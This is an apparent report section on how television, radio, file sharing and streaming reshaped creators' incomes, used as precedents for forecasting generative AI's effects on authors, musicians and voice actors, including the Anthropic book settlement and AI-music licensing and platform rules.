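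Koenig used census data from 1940 to 1970 to compare the wages of entertainers, including actors, musicians, dancers and athletes, across 722 local labour markets. He tested whether wages changed more where a television station opened than where none did, and found a very uneven effect.

| Position in the national wage distribution | Effect of a local station on the number of entertainers there |
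|---|---|
| Top 1% | Roughly doubled |
| 95th to 99th percentile | Rose by about half, but the true effect could be zero |
| 90th to 95th percentile | Rose slightly |
| 25th to 90th percentile | Fell |
| Bottom quarter | Rose |

Koenig also estimated that, within a local market, a station raised the share of entertainers' income going to the top 10% by about 26%, to the top 1% by 57%, and to the top 0.1% by 97%. These estimates are less certain than the results in the table because he had to assume a mathematical shape for the distribution of the highest incomes. When he used a smaller set of more comparable places, the increase for the top 1% was 38%.

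Total employment of entertainers fell by an estimated 13% in places that could receive a television signal, whether or not they had their own station. The true fall could be anywhere from about 1% to more than 20%. The income figures cover wages, so they may miss fees paid to self-employed performers.

A prosperous town might have attracted both a television station and well-paid entertainers, in which case the station would not have caused the high pay. Koenig could check this because several places that were next in line for a station had to wait. In 1948 the Federal Communications Commission, which licensed the stations, discovered that it had misjudged how far signals would interfere with one another and stopped issuing licences for four years. If local prosperity explained the results, top incomes in entertainment should have risen in the waiting places too, but they didn't. Television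 stations also didn't raise the number of top earners among doctors, engineers, managers and other well-paid professionals nearby.

The effect also disappeared once stations no longer had to film their own shows. After the videotape recorder arrived in 1956, they could show recordings made elsewhere, and filming moved to national centres. By 1969, places that had once filmed their own shows no longer had unusually many top-earning entertainers. Pandit tried to become famous nationally but failed. He reportedly went back to teaching piano and playing at events such as shopping mall openings.

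Television mainly gave established performers a larger audience, rather than making stars of people who had had little success on stage. Koenig found 59 television stars of 1949 in the 1940 census. After adjusting for age, education and sex, about 60% of them had been in the top tenth of earners, and fewer than 5% had been in the bottom tenth.

However, top performers' pay rose sharply only where several stations competed for talent. It hardly rose in places with one station, which could apparently keep most of the gains from the larger audience.

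Television gives the strongest causal evidence of the cases in this section. Sound reached most American cinemas within a few years, just as the economy collapsed, and we can't observe what would have happened in those cinemas without it. Television stations opened at different times under a government plan, and the licensing freeze accidentally created a comparison group. Even so, people seldom cite television as a precedent for AI. This may be because the people who lost out to television were scattered and left little trace, whereas the cinema musicians' union advertised against mechanical music in some 600 newspapers. It may also be because people remember television for the stars it created.

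### Would AI have the same effect?

Musicians still had to perform the recordings that replaced cinema pianists, but generative AI can produce a new song or voice-over without anyone performing. If a company uses an AI-made voice-over instead of hiring an actor, it keeps the saving or pays part of it to a software firm, and no other actor earns more. This reduces c, the fraction of spending that reaches human creators, whereas television mainly changed s, each creator's share of that fraction.

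AI also can't do much to extend the reach of a hit song, because streaming services already deliver songs worldwide at almost no extra cost. In Koenig's terms, φ is already low for recorded music. Anyone who expects AI to repeat television's effect needs to identify something that still limits how many people a star can serve.

One such limit is time, because an actor who narrates audiobooks can read only one book at once. If a famous narrator licenses a synthetic copy of her voice, publishers can use it for hundreds of books simultaneously and may stop hiring less famous narrators. This would be a scale effect much like television's, but it requires listeners to care who is reading and the actor to have enough control over her voice to charge for it. If listeners will accept any pleasant voice, publishers can use one that belongs to nobody, and famous narrators will lose work along with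 everyone else.

Language also limits how large an audience a performance can reach. When a film is dubbed, local actors usually replace the star's voice. AI dubbing could keep the star's own voice in every language, which would make her more valuable abroad and take work from the local actors. Stars who sing or present programmes in widely spoken languages might also draw audiences away from local performers in smaller countries, much as a television station did from performers in neighbouring towns.

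Stars could also use AI to produce more. A bestselling novelist who writes one book a year might publish three, and readers might buy the extra two instead of books by other authors. This effect is probably weaker than the others, because fans have limited time to read and some would not want a book that AI had partly written.

Even in these cases, stars might not receive much of the gain. Koenig's results for towns with one station suggest that a narrator will earn little from licensing her voice if only one company can buy it.

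AI could also lower the top share by helping average performers produce work almost as good as the best. They would become closer substitutes for the stars, which would weaken Rosen's second condition. Stars would then depend more on the shared fame that Adler described.

Television should therefore get more weight in a forecast for well-known actors, presenters and singers who can license their voices than in one for textbook illustrators, whose buyers rarely care who drew the pictures.

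A rising top share would not by itself show that AI was having a scale effect. Suppose the top 1% of narrators earn £4 million a year in total and the rest earn £6 million. If publishers replace some ordinary narrators with synthetic voices and the rest now earn £4 million, the top share rises from 40% to 50%, although no star earns more. If publishers use the stars' licensed voices instead, the top 1% might earn £5.5 million and the rest £3.5 million, which would raise the top share to 61%. To tell these cases apart, a forecaster needs to know how much the top earners make as well as their share of the total.

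A scale effect should also raise incomes proportionally more for the top 0.1% than for the top 1%, and more for the top 1% than for the top 10%, as television did. Small surveys include too few top earners to show this, so researchers would need tax records or royalty statements. If good AI dubbing reaches some languages years before others, researchers could compare the incomes of stars and local voice actors across those languages, as Koenig did across towns, to help identify the cause of any income changes.

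## Radio: free listening, licence fees and today's AI licences

Like records and television, radio gave performers a larger audience. But radio listeners paid nothing, so a creator's income from broadcasting depended on who could make the station pay.

### How songwriters won a fee

The first commercial American stations went on air in late 1920, and by 1923 there were more than 500. Songwriters and publishers complained that free broadcasts were already cutting their earnings. Their organisation, the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP), could act on the complaint. It had been collecting a percentage of theatres' box office since it was founded in 1914, but radio stations had no box office.

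The Copyright Act of 1909 gave the owner of a song control over public performances for profit. Mills (1922), in *Does Broadcasting a Song Constitute "A Public Performance for Profit?"*, set out the opinion of ASCAP's lawyer, Nathan Burkan, that a broadcast was such a performance. Listeners paid no fee, but station operators expected to profit, then mainly by selling radio sets. Mills admitted that nobody had yet worked out how to collect the money. In 1923 a federal court in New Jersey accepted the argument in a case against Bamberger's, a department store that ran a station and advertised itself on air.

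ASCAP sold stations a collective licence, which is one permission covering many works, with the fee shared among their owners. From 1932 it charged 5% of a station's advertising revenue, according to Radio World's *This Boycott Changed American Music*. A station that sold $100,000 of advertising paid $5,000, no matter how many songs it played. ASCAP split the money equally between writers and publishers, and paid established writers much more than newcomers.

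Performers on records got nothing from American stations. A recording contains both a song and a performance of it, and federal copyright didn't cover the recorded performance until 1972. Even then, stations could play a record without asking the singer or the record company. Since 1995 American law has given owners of recordings a right over some digital transmissions, but not over ordinary radio. Some other countries, including Canada, make stations pay for recordings.

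This gap cost performers little at first, because early stations mostly broadcast live music and paid the musicians for each performance. It cost them much more once stations switched to records.

### The boycott of 1941

In 1940 ASCAP announced that it would triple its fees. Broadcasters objected that radio made songs popular and so increased sales, but ASCAP refused to back down. From 1 January 1941 the networks and most stations stopped playing ASCAP's catalogue of more than a million songs.

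The broadcasters had prepared for this in 1939 by founding their own licensing agency, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI), and setting aside $1.5 million for new compositions. BMI still had too few songs, and *Radio World* calls most of them third-rate. Stations filled the time with tunes that were out of copyright, and played Stephen Foster's "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair" so often that *Time* joked her hair had turned grey. They also played Latin American songs, and the country music and Black popular music that ASCAP had thought beneath it.

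ASCAP settled for 2.75% of the networks' advertising sales and 2.25% of local stations', roughly half its old rate. No court disputed its legal right, but its customers had shown they could manage without its songs for ten months. Songwriters whom ASCAP had ignored now had an agency that wanted their work and an audience that had heard it. Radio World credits the boycott with launching country music and rhythm and blues nationally. That probably overstates its effect, since both styles had growing audiences of their own, but the boycott clearly moved some income from established songwriters to outsiders.

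### Did radio raise or lower record sales?

Broadcasters have also argued that they shouldn't pay performers because airplay sells music. In *Statement before the Committee on the Judiciary Regarding HR 848*, the economist Stan Liebowitz told Congress that it is a mistake to infer airplay's effect on the whole market from its effect on one record. Heavy airplay will sell more copies of a song, but people can't listen to records while they listen to the radio, and Americans spent about four times as long on radio as on records. Airplay can therefore determine which records people buy while reducing how many they buy.

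Part of Liebowitz's evidence comes from the 1920s. American record sales were worth more than $1.1 billion in 1921, in 2004 prices, but fell by almost half in the early and middle 1920s, while the economy was strong and radio was spreading. By 1932 they had fallen by more than 90%, though Liebowitz attributes much of the later fall to the Depression.

Radio is unlikely to explain the whole of the earlier fall in record sales. *Measuring the Impact of Radio Play on Record Sales* (Liebowitz, 2006) notes that only about 20% of households had a radio in 1926. To halve the market on their own, those households would have had to buy half of all records beforehand and then stop completely. Liebowitz argues that radios and records both sold mainly to better-off families, so radio had reached a larger share of record buyers than of households. Even so, radio would have needed an implausibly strong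 effect on those buyers to account for the whole fall.

*Audible Struggle*, a business history of the American phonograph industry from 1899 to 1939, argues that historians have overestimated radio's threat in the 1920s, partly because they relied on suspect figures. It draws mainly on Census Bureau data. A few companies controlled the industry through patents until the end of the First World War. That control collapsed in the early interwar years, when there was also a recession, and the industry had to reorganise around competing products. Some of the fall in revenue could therefore have happened without radio.

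Liebowitz ran two other tests. Britain had little pop radio until the early 1970s, when the government allowed commercial stations to compete with the BBC. If airplay increased total sales, British sales should then have grown faster than American ones, but he found no sign that they did. He also compared changes in radio listening and album sales across 99 American cities between 1998 and 2003. Where listening rose relative to other cities, sales tended to fall. His estimate implies that cutting music radio listening by an hour a day, or nearly half, would raise album sales by almost 30%, but the result was only borderline significant.

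James Dertouzos's study for the National Association of Broadcasters, the stations' trade body, also covered 99 cities but found the opposite. It measured how often stations played songs rather than how long people listened. Liebowitz thought the studies most likely disagreed because of a data error in one of them. He offered to exchange data, but the association refused. Radio probably didn't raise total record sales and may have lowered them, though nobody has measured the effect well.

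The promotional argument is weaker for generative AI than it was for radio. A listener who liked a song on the radio could find out who sang it and buy the record. An AI-made song usually comes without credits for the musicians whose recordings the developer used, so hearing it doesn't lead listeners to them.

### The recording ban and the fund it won

Performers had no copyright claim on radio stations, but they had a strong union, the American Federation of Musicians, whose cinema members had lost their jobs to sound films. *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953) reports that the union had such control over the trade that a professional outside it could not normally earn a living. The union's president, James Caesar Petrillo, ordered members to stop making records from 1 August 1942. Decca gave in after about a year, but Columbia and RCA Victor held out until November 1944. An appeal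 from President Roosevelt failed to end the ban.

The record companies agreed to pay the union a royalty on every record they sold, from a fraction of a cent on the cheapest to about five cents on the most expensive. Radio stations paid nothing, although their use of records was one of the union's main complaints. The union spent the money hiring musicians, whether or not they had made a record, to play free concerts in places such as parks, schools and hospitals.

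At one cent a record, the fund would collect $1 million a year from sales of 100 million records, or less than $10 for each of the union's more than 100,000 members. It paid for some work but could not replace the jobs lost to recordings. In 1947 Congress outlawed funds that a union alone controlled, and after a second recording ban in 1948 an independent trustee took over the payments.

The ban also helped singers and hurt instrumentalists. Singers did not belong to the musicians' union, so they kept recording, with vocal groups in place of bands. Instrumentalists gave up their recording fees while singers stayed in the public eye.

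### The Anthropic book settlement

AI developers, like the first radio stations, mostly used creative work before agreeing to pay for it. The largest payment so far comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. Three authors sued it in 2024. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that training AI on legally acquired books was fair use, but downloading pirated copies was not. Copyright law allows fair use without permission. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026 (ABC News, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026).

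Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan of what each book will bring.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | $101,561,111 |
| Lawyers' expenses | $2,635,197 |
| Reserve for administration | $18,220,000 |
| Awards to the three authors who sued | $45,000 |
| Left for rights holders | $1,377,538,692 |
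| Per book, for 440,490 claimed books | $3,127 |

For most trade and university press books still with a publisher, the default is an equal split, so the author's side gets about $1,564. Authors who own all the rights, such as self-published authors, keep the whole sum. If every book followed the equal split, authors would receive about 46% of the $1.5 billion. The true share will differ, because some authors are sole owners and educational books have no default split.

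*Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, the Authors Guild's guide for claimants, gives the first instalment as $2,203.56 per book, due in the week of 23 November 2026. The rest depends on Anthropic's final payment into the fund, due within 30 days of its stock market flotation, which also took place in November. Payment will take longer for books whose claimants disagree about the split.

Every eligible book earns the same amount, whether it sold a million copies or 300. This division is unusually equal, since ASCAP's system favoured established writers and royalties follow sales. The payments slightly reduce the top earners' share of authors' income in the year the money arrives.

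The inequality comes from the eligibility rules. Anthropic reportedly downloaded about 7 million copies, but after removing duplicates and ineligible works the parties counted only about 500,000 titles, according to the Authors Guild. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number and timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Many contracts leave registration to the publisher, so an author could lose about $1,500 because the publisher did not register the book in time. Macmillan has offered to compensate its authors for such failures.

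### Licences for AI music

Suno and Udio make software that generates complete songs from written requests. The three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued both in June 2024. In autumn 2025 Universal settled with Udio, and Warner settled with both. Suno has since also signed licences with BMG and Believe, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026), and on 9 September 2026 it replaced its old models with new ones.

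The parties have kept the sums confidential, but a rough calculation suggests what a fee like radio's would raise. According to NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026), Suno's chief executive said in February 2026 that it had more than two million paying subscribers. If two million subscribers each paid $10 a month, Suno would take in $240 million a year, and ASCAP's old rate of 5% would raise $12 million. That is less than 0.2% of American music publishers' 2025 revenue of $7.3 billion. Suno may grow, and record companies may have obtained a much higher rate.

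How much of the money reaches musicians is already in dispute. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, the union that stopped recording in 1942, sued Universal and Warner, alleging that they licensed recordings to Suno and Udio without notifying or paying the session musicians who played on them. The case depends on a clause in the union's contract requiring notice and negotiated payment when a company puts a recording to a "new use" (Houghton, 2026, *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*).

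The companies reply that the contract sets no rate for AI and that the union should bargain for one rather than sue. In mid-September the judge was still considering their request to dismiss the case. If he refuses, the companies may have to disclose the deals. The case covers only session musicians. Featured artists have their own contracts. KSL's *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* describes the licensed music as coming from "participating artists", but their rates aren't public either.

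Suno's new models also show the limits of a record company's bargaining power. Suno trained them on licensed music from its partners and information about which songs its users preferred, without recordings from Universal or Sony. Universal and Sony can still win damages for the older models. But if subscribers are satisfied with the new models, Suno needs Universal's and Sony's catalogues less, much as radio stations needed ASCAP less once they had found other songs.

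### What the courts have decided

American courts have not settled whether developers must pay to train on copyrighted work. Alsup said that developers who bought the books did not also have to pay to train on them. In the same month, Vince Chhabria, another federal judge in California, also ruled for the developer, Meta, on the evidence before him. But he suggested that AI could often harm authors unlawfully by flooding the market with competing books. Record companies are making a similar argument against Suno.

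In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a decision that the developer Ross Intelligence had no fair use defence for copying case summaries from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters to build a rival search tool. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reported that the opinion would bind lower courts in that region, though the judges had at first kept it under seal. Ross's tool searched for cases and did not write new text, so a court could still treat generative AI differently.

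Other cases could change the legal position within a year. Universal and Sony's original suit against Suno covers 560 recordings, and their second covers more than 60,000. In October, Suno asked the court to pause the second suit until it rules on fair use in the first, where the main motions are not due until 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. At a late October hearing, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery", Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported.

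GEMA, Germany's collecting society for songwriters and publishers, won a copyright case against Suno in Munich on 31 July 2026. Its counterparts in Denmark and Canada, Koda and SOCAN, have also sued. A collecting society can bring a case that few songwriters could afford alone, and it already has a system for dividing the money if it wins. Illustrators and session musicians in many countries have no body with comparable rights.

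Legislators could also require payment without waiting for the courts. A statutory remuneration scheme entitles creators to payment but usually doesn't let them refuse the use of their work. In December 2025 a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed letting developers train on any work they had lawfully obtained, in return for a royalty on their AI revenue that a central body would collect and distribute. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would make developers pay for the protected works they use.

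Such schemes would pay creators who can't afford to sue, but the effect on incomes would depend on the rate and on how the collecting body divided the money. A flat sum per work would favour people who have made many works, while a payment based on popularity would favour stars.

### Past work and new work

Radio can serve as a precedent because whether creators were paid depended largely on whether they held a right they could enforce. Songwriters had copyright and ASCAP. Performers had neither, and their union won a royalty on record sales only by stopping members from recording. AI payments have so far followed the same pattern, since only authors with registered books have a claim on Anthropic. Radio therefore deserves more weight in forecasts for trade authors and songwriters than in forecasts for illustrators who sold their copyright outright.

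But radio kept paying for new work, which AI developers may not do. Stations needed new hits every month, and each new hit gave its writer a claim on that year's fees. A developer can train on a book once and then use the model to produce text that competes with the author's next book. Licences that pay a share of ongoing revenue would be more like radio's, but they too may pay for old recordings while listeners and clients need fewer new ones.

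A novelist with two eligible books, each with a publisher, receives about $3,127 from the Anthropic settlement. If AI reduces her writing income by $2,000 a year, the payment covers the loss for about 19 months. A novelist who publishes her first book in 2027 faces the same competition from AI but receives nothing from the settlement.

The musicians' fund of the 1940s, by contrast, used a royalty on recordings to hire musicians for new performances, so even those who had never made a record could benefit. A levy on AI revenue that paid for new books, pictures or concerts would work similarly. The main AI settlements and licences to date instead pay the owners of existing work, which helps established creators more than newcomers and does little to sustain demand for new work by either.

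## Napster, streaming and AI-made songs: one royalty pool and more claimants

Radio stations eventually paid songwriters for the songs they broadcast. Napster, which opened in June 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers without paying anyone. Record companies sued and the service shut down in July 2001, but its users moved to similar ones. Streaming services later persuaded many listeners to pay again, and people who upload AI-made songs now compete for a share of that money.

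### Revenue from 1999 to 2025

Worldwide recorded-music revenue peaked at about $22 billion in 1999. By 2014 it had dropped to $14 billion, according to the magazine of WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Over the next decade Spotify, the largest streaming service, grew from 15 million subscribers to 263 million. The *Global Music Report 2026* from IFPI, the record industry's international trade body, put 2025 revenue at $31.7 billion.

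| Year | Revenue | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | about $22 billion | about $43 billion |
| 2014 | $14 billion | about $19 billion |
| 2025 | $31.7 billion | $31.7 billion |

Revenue in 2025 was 44% above the 1999 peak without adjusting for inflation, but about a quarter below it after adjusting. In real terms, the industry had regained only a little over half of what it lost.

The correction uses American consumer prices, which only roughly fit a worldwide total. IFPI also converts past sales at current exchange rates, so the 1999 figure changes slightly between editions. These totals are wholesale (Music Business Worldwide, *Global recorded music revenues hit $31.7B in 2025, up 6.4% YoY*, 2026). They cover what labels, distributors and artists receive, so they leave out the services' share and concert tickets.

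### How much of the fall did file sharing cause?

*The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales* (Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf, 2007) is the best-known study to find that downloads had no statistically significant effect on album sales. It compared 1.75 million downloads, recorded over 17 weeks in late 2002, with American sales of 680 albums. People both buy and download popular albums, so a simple comparison would make downloading appear to increase sales. To avoid this bias, the study used the timing of German school holidays. About one in six American downloads came from a computer in Germany, and German teenagers shared more files when they were out of school, so the holidays made downloading easier for Americans without changing how much they wanted to buy an album.

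Stan Liebowitz, the economist who doubted that airplay raised total record sales, disputed nearly all of this. He thought German holidays were unlikely to have changed American downloading much, and he could not rerun the analysis because the authors did not release their download data. As he had with radio, he also objected that comparing one album with another can't show what happened to the whole market.

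Stan Liebowitz's *Testing File Sharing's Impact on Music Album Sales in Cities* (2008) compared 99 American cities. Album sales fell most where internet access spread fastest, and he concluded that file sharing caused the entire decline. But internet access also gave people games, websites and other entertainment, and his method can only partly separate their effects from those of file sharing.

*Piracy on the High C's* (Rob and Waldfogel, 2006), a study of American college students, reached a result between the two. It found that every five albums students downloaded replaced about one purchase, and possibly more. Downloading cut their average spending on hit albums from $126 to $100, but they valued the extra music at about $70. Listeners gained more than sellers lost, but their gain did not replace the lost income of musicians who relied on sales.

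Liebowitz is probably right about the direction of the effect, but its size is less certain. Sales may also have fallen because buyers had nearly finished replacing their vinyl records with CDs, and because from 2003 Apple's iTunes shop let them buy one song for 99 cents instead of a whole album. But iTunes can't explain the start of the decline, since it opened after sales had been falling for several years.

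### Good new music kept coming

Record companies warned that musicians would make less good music if they couldn't sell it. Joel Waldfogel tested this in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products* (2012), using three measures of the quality of each year's music. One used critics' lists of the best albums of all time, and the other two used sales and airplay to see how well each year's songs held their audience as they aged. None showed a fall in quality after Napster, and the sales and airplay measures suggested a rise.

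His explanation is that recording, distributing and promoting a song became much cheaper at the same time. More people could release songs, and because nobody can reliably predict which songs listeners will like, more attempts produced more good ones. A supply of good music is therefore poor evidence that musicians are earning well, since they may be recording at home and working another job.

### What musicians earn from streaming

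As revenue recovered, the three biggest record companies raised the share they paid to signed artists from 31.0% in 2016 to 35.5% in 2024, according to IFPI. Both R and c in the identity rose for these artists as a group. But the figure combines global stars with all the other signed artists, and leaves out artists who use the companies only for distribution.

Britain's Intellectual Property Office commissioned a wider study, *Music Creators' Earnings in the Digital Era* (Hesmondhalgh, Osborne and colleagues, 2021). Of the music creators surveyed, 47% earned less than £10,000 from music in 2019, including money from concerts and teaching.

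*Music and streaming* (2022), a report by Britain's competition authority, found that the number of artists with music on streaming services doubled from about 200,000 in 2014 to 400,000 in 2020, and that the top 0.4% of artists received more than 60% of plays. An artist with a million British plays a month could expect to earn about £12,000 a year, or a tenth of a penny a play. British listeners played about 138 billion songs in 2021. On those figures, the other 99.6% of artists averaged less than £140 a year each from British streaming.

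The authority found that neither record companies nor streaming services appeared to be keeping the missing money as large excess profits. Listeners got much of the benefit, because the price of a subscription had fallen by more than 20% in real terms since 2009.

Plays are still very concentrated. The consultancy OC&C estimated that the top 0.2% of roughly 230 million tracks get 60–80% of listening, while about 90% get fewer than 1,000 plays a year (Advanced Television, *How the music Industry is battling AI music flood*, 2026). Payouts follow plays, and Spotify reports that nearly 1,500 artists each generated more than $1 million on the service in 2024, while the artist ranked 100,000th generated about $6,000, ten times what the artist at that rank generated in 2014. Record companies and managers take their shares of these amounts before the artists are paid.

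### Concerts

In 2002 David Bowie predicted that music would become like running water and told musicians to prepare for a lot of touring. The economist Alan Krueger built a theory on the remark in *The Economics of Real Superstars* (2005). In his theory, bands had a reason to keep tickets cheap when concerts helped sell records. File sharing weakened that reason, and ticket prices rose much faster than inflation. In 2002 the 35 top-earning touring acts made about seven and a half times as much from concerts as from records.

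Concert income is very unequal too. Krueger found that the top 1% of touring artists took 26% of ticket revenue in 1982 and 56% in 2003. Some of that rise came before Napster, so file sharing can't be the whole cause. Concert income was still concentrated in 2024, when Taylor Swift's tour took roughly $1 billion of the $9.5 billion that the trade magazine *Pollstar* counted for the world's hundred biggest tours.

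*Supply Responses to Digital Distribution* (Mortimer, Nosko and Sorensen, 2012) found that file sharing reduced album sales but raised small artists' concert revenue, perhaps because more people had heard of them. The concert revenue of well-known acts barely changed. Songwriters who didn't perform and musicians who worked only in studios had no ticket sales to benefit from.

### How a pro-rata pool divides the money

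Most streaming services put a share of their revenue into a pro-rata pool, a royalty fund that they divide according to each track's share of all plays. The payment per play is therefore not fixed. If the pool is $1 million and listeners play songs 250 million times, each play earns $0.004.

Suppose AI-made tracks take 5% of plays and the pool does not grow. Those plays might replace plays of human-made songs, or they might be additional, for example because people leave background music on for longer.

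| | No AI plays | AI plays replace others | AI plays are additional |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plays | 250 million | 250 million | 263.2 million |
| Payment per play | $0.0040 | $0.0040 | $0.0038 |
| Plays of human-made tracks | 250 million | 237.5 million | 250 million |
| Paid for human-made tracks | $1,000,000 | $950,000 | $950,000 |

Human-made tracks together lose 5% whether a thousand AI uploads or ten million share those plays. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, who study the economics of music, note that a million songs with one play each earn as much as one song with a million plays. That is true of a simple pool but no longer of Spotify, which since 2024 has paid nothing for tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in a year.

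If AI plays are additional, every human-made track earns 5% less, but if they replace other plays, the loss falls on whichever musicians listeners stop playing. For example, if makers of ambient and sleep music had 25 million of the 250 million plays, worth $100,000, and all 12.5 million AI plays replaced plays of their music, their income would halve and nobody else's would change.

Royalties for human-made tracks can rise even as AI-made songs take a share of the pool, provided the pool grows fast enough. Subscription streaming revenue rose 8.8% in 2025, so if AI had taken 5% of plays that year, human-made tracks would still have earned 3.4% more. But that money is also split among more people. MIDiA Research's *The future of the music creator economy* estimates that the number of musicians worldwide grew by 33% between 2020 and 2025, or about 6% a year. At that rate, the 3.4% gain becomes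 a fall of about 2% per musician.

MIDiA Research counts many more "music creators", a group that includes users of AI music software and grew by 167% to 148.7 million. Most of them probably make songs for fun, and only those who upload their songs have any claim on the royalty pool.

Pro-rata pools also attract fraud. A $10 subscription might put $7 into the pool, but a bot using that account to play 31-second tracks nonstop can play about 84,000 in a month. At $0.004 per play, those would earn $334 for whoever uploaded the tracks. Playing one song that often is easy to spot, so fraudsters want many songs, and AI supplies them cheaply. In 2024 American prosecutors accused a North Carolina musician of collecting more than $10 million by having bots play hundreds of thousands of AI-made tracks.

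### How much AI music people upload and play

AI's share of uploads is many times its share of listening on both large services that have published the two figures.

| Service | AI share of new tracks | AI share of listening |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer, October 2026 | More than 50% on peak days | 1–3% |
| Apple Music, August 2026 | More than a third | Less than 0.5% |
| Tidal, November 2026 | 43% over 90 days | Not published |

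The Apple figures come from *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* (Alston, 2026). On 6 November, the busiest day for AI music at Tidal, a smaller service, AI tracks made up more than 60% of deliveries, according to *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026). Yet 96% of Tidal's AI tracks had no plays in the previous three months, according to *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9* (Boles, 2026).

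Wendel reports that up to 85% of plays of fully AI-made tracks on Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent. If that still holds, genuine plays of these tracks could be as low as 0.15–0.45% of all plays on the service, which is close to Apple's figure. Deezer excludes the fraudulent plays it detects from its royalty calculation, so in the $1 million example AI tracks would then take about $1,500 to $4,500 from everyone else.

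All these figures count only tracks that a service has identified as entirely AI-made, so they miss undetected AI tracks and songs made partly with AI. Small amounts of AI music have spread widely. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-made track in their playlists. In the survey itself, 74% of streaming users thought they had none.

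A few AI acts have found real audiences. *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV 2026* (Schomer, 2026) includes a list of 14 of the most popular from the data company Luminate. By late February 2026 the biggest had about 117 million American plays, worth roughly $470,000 at $0.004 each. All 14 together had about 522 million, which is at most about one in two thousand of the more than a trillion songs Americans play each year. Several acts reached *Billboard* charts, but Schomer compares their audiences to those of typical emerging artists.

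Such an act usually has a person behind it, as the R&B singer Xania Monet has Telisha Jones, who created her. If a forecaster counts Jones as a creator, her royalties stay within c and she is a new competitor for s, much like someone who bought a cheap synthesiser in 1985. If the forecaster doesn't count her, the same royalties reduce c. The forecaster has to choose one definition before comparing any figures, because the same royalties can be classed as either an effect of new entry or a loss to human creators as a group.

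OC&C concluded that AI makes songs easier to produce but no easier to get heard, and has so far reinforced the dominance of the most popular tracks. The low listening figures support this. But services decide what to recommend, and some deliberately keep AI tracks out of their recommendations. OC&C's conclusion might not hold if a large service promoted AI music because it was cheaper to license.

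### What the services allow

| Service | Rules on AI-made tracks by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bandcamp | Banned them in January 2026 |
| Tidal | Stopped their royalties in June 2026; bans fully AI-made tracks from 9 December |
| Deezer | Labels them and keeps them out of recommendations; plans to let users hide them from search |
| Spotify | Filters spam, gives AI acts a badge, and allows voice clones only with the artist's permission |
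| Apple Music | Requires suppliers to disclose AI use; plans a visible label |
| YouTube | Requires uploaders to disclose AI use |

In July 2026, Deezer began deleting fully AI-made tracks that fraudsters had used or that nobody had played for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. Spotify said in October that it had removed 75 million AI tracks.

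Tidal expects to delete about 29 million songs under its ban on AI-made music. It loses little by doing so, since hardly anyone plays them, and Boles doubts that a service making real money from AI tracks would ban them so readily. Tidal's decision in June to stop paying royalties on these tracks probably did more to protect musicians.

Bans and royalty cuts rely on software that can make mistakes. Tidal uses a detector whose maker claims it wrongly flags fewer than 0.02% of human-made tracks. Tidal expects to reject 80,000 to 85,000 AI tracks a day, which implies that it receives about 110,000 other tracks a day. At the claimed rate, the detector could wrongly flag up to about 20 of those a day, or 8,000 a year. Boles found no description of how a musician could appeal.

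The supply of AI songs could also shrink if song generators restrict downloads. Tidal attributes 94% of the AI tracks it has tagged to Suno. Schomer reported in March that Suno would let only paying subscribers download songs, and would charge them extra above a limit. But Tidal received its highest daily number of AI tracks eight months after that report.

### Listeners like AI songs until they know

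In one of two experiments in 2024, Friedrichsen and colleagues had people rate electronic dance music, both single songs and playlists, with or without a label saying that AI had made it. The label made no difference to the ratings, whether or not the songs had vocals.

The other experiment added pop and compared AI-made songs with human-made ones. Listeners who didn't know which songs were AI-made said they were more likely to replay those. When the researchers disclosed that AI had made a song, people were less keen to hear it again and less willing to pay for it. Pop listeners accounted for most of this change. Perhaps they care more about who is singing, while people listening to dance music mainly want something to dance to. Two experiments are too few to settle that, and many dance fans are devoted to particular DJs.

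Surveys also show growing dislike of AI-made music. Luminate asked Americans whether knowing that AI had made a piece of music would make them more or less interested in it. The share answering "less" exceeded the share answering "more" by 13 percentage points in May 2025 and by 20 points that November, and the gap widened most among the youngest listeners. But people may not act the way they tell surveys they will. In the *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, 80% wanted labels on all AI music, but only 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-made songs.

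Labels on AI-made songs should therefore protect some musicians much more than others. A singer whose fans follow her life and read her lyrics benefits if labels help those fans avoid imitations. OC&C found that AI music was catching on fastest as background music and in advertising and social media clips, where few people look at the credits. A café owner who wants three hours of quiet piano may never see the label.

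### From Napster to AI

Napster reduced R because it let people get existing songs without paying. When an AI-made song is added to a streaming service, subscribers pay the same fee as before, and the new song competes with existing ones for a share of it. The fact that file sharing halved recorded-music revenue is therefore not a good reason to expect AI to do the same.

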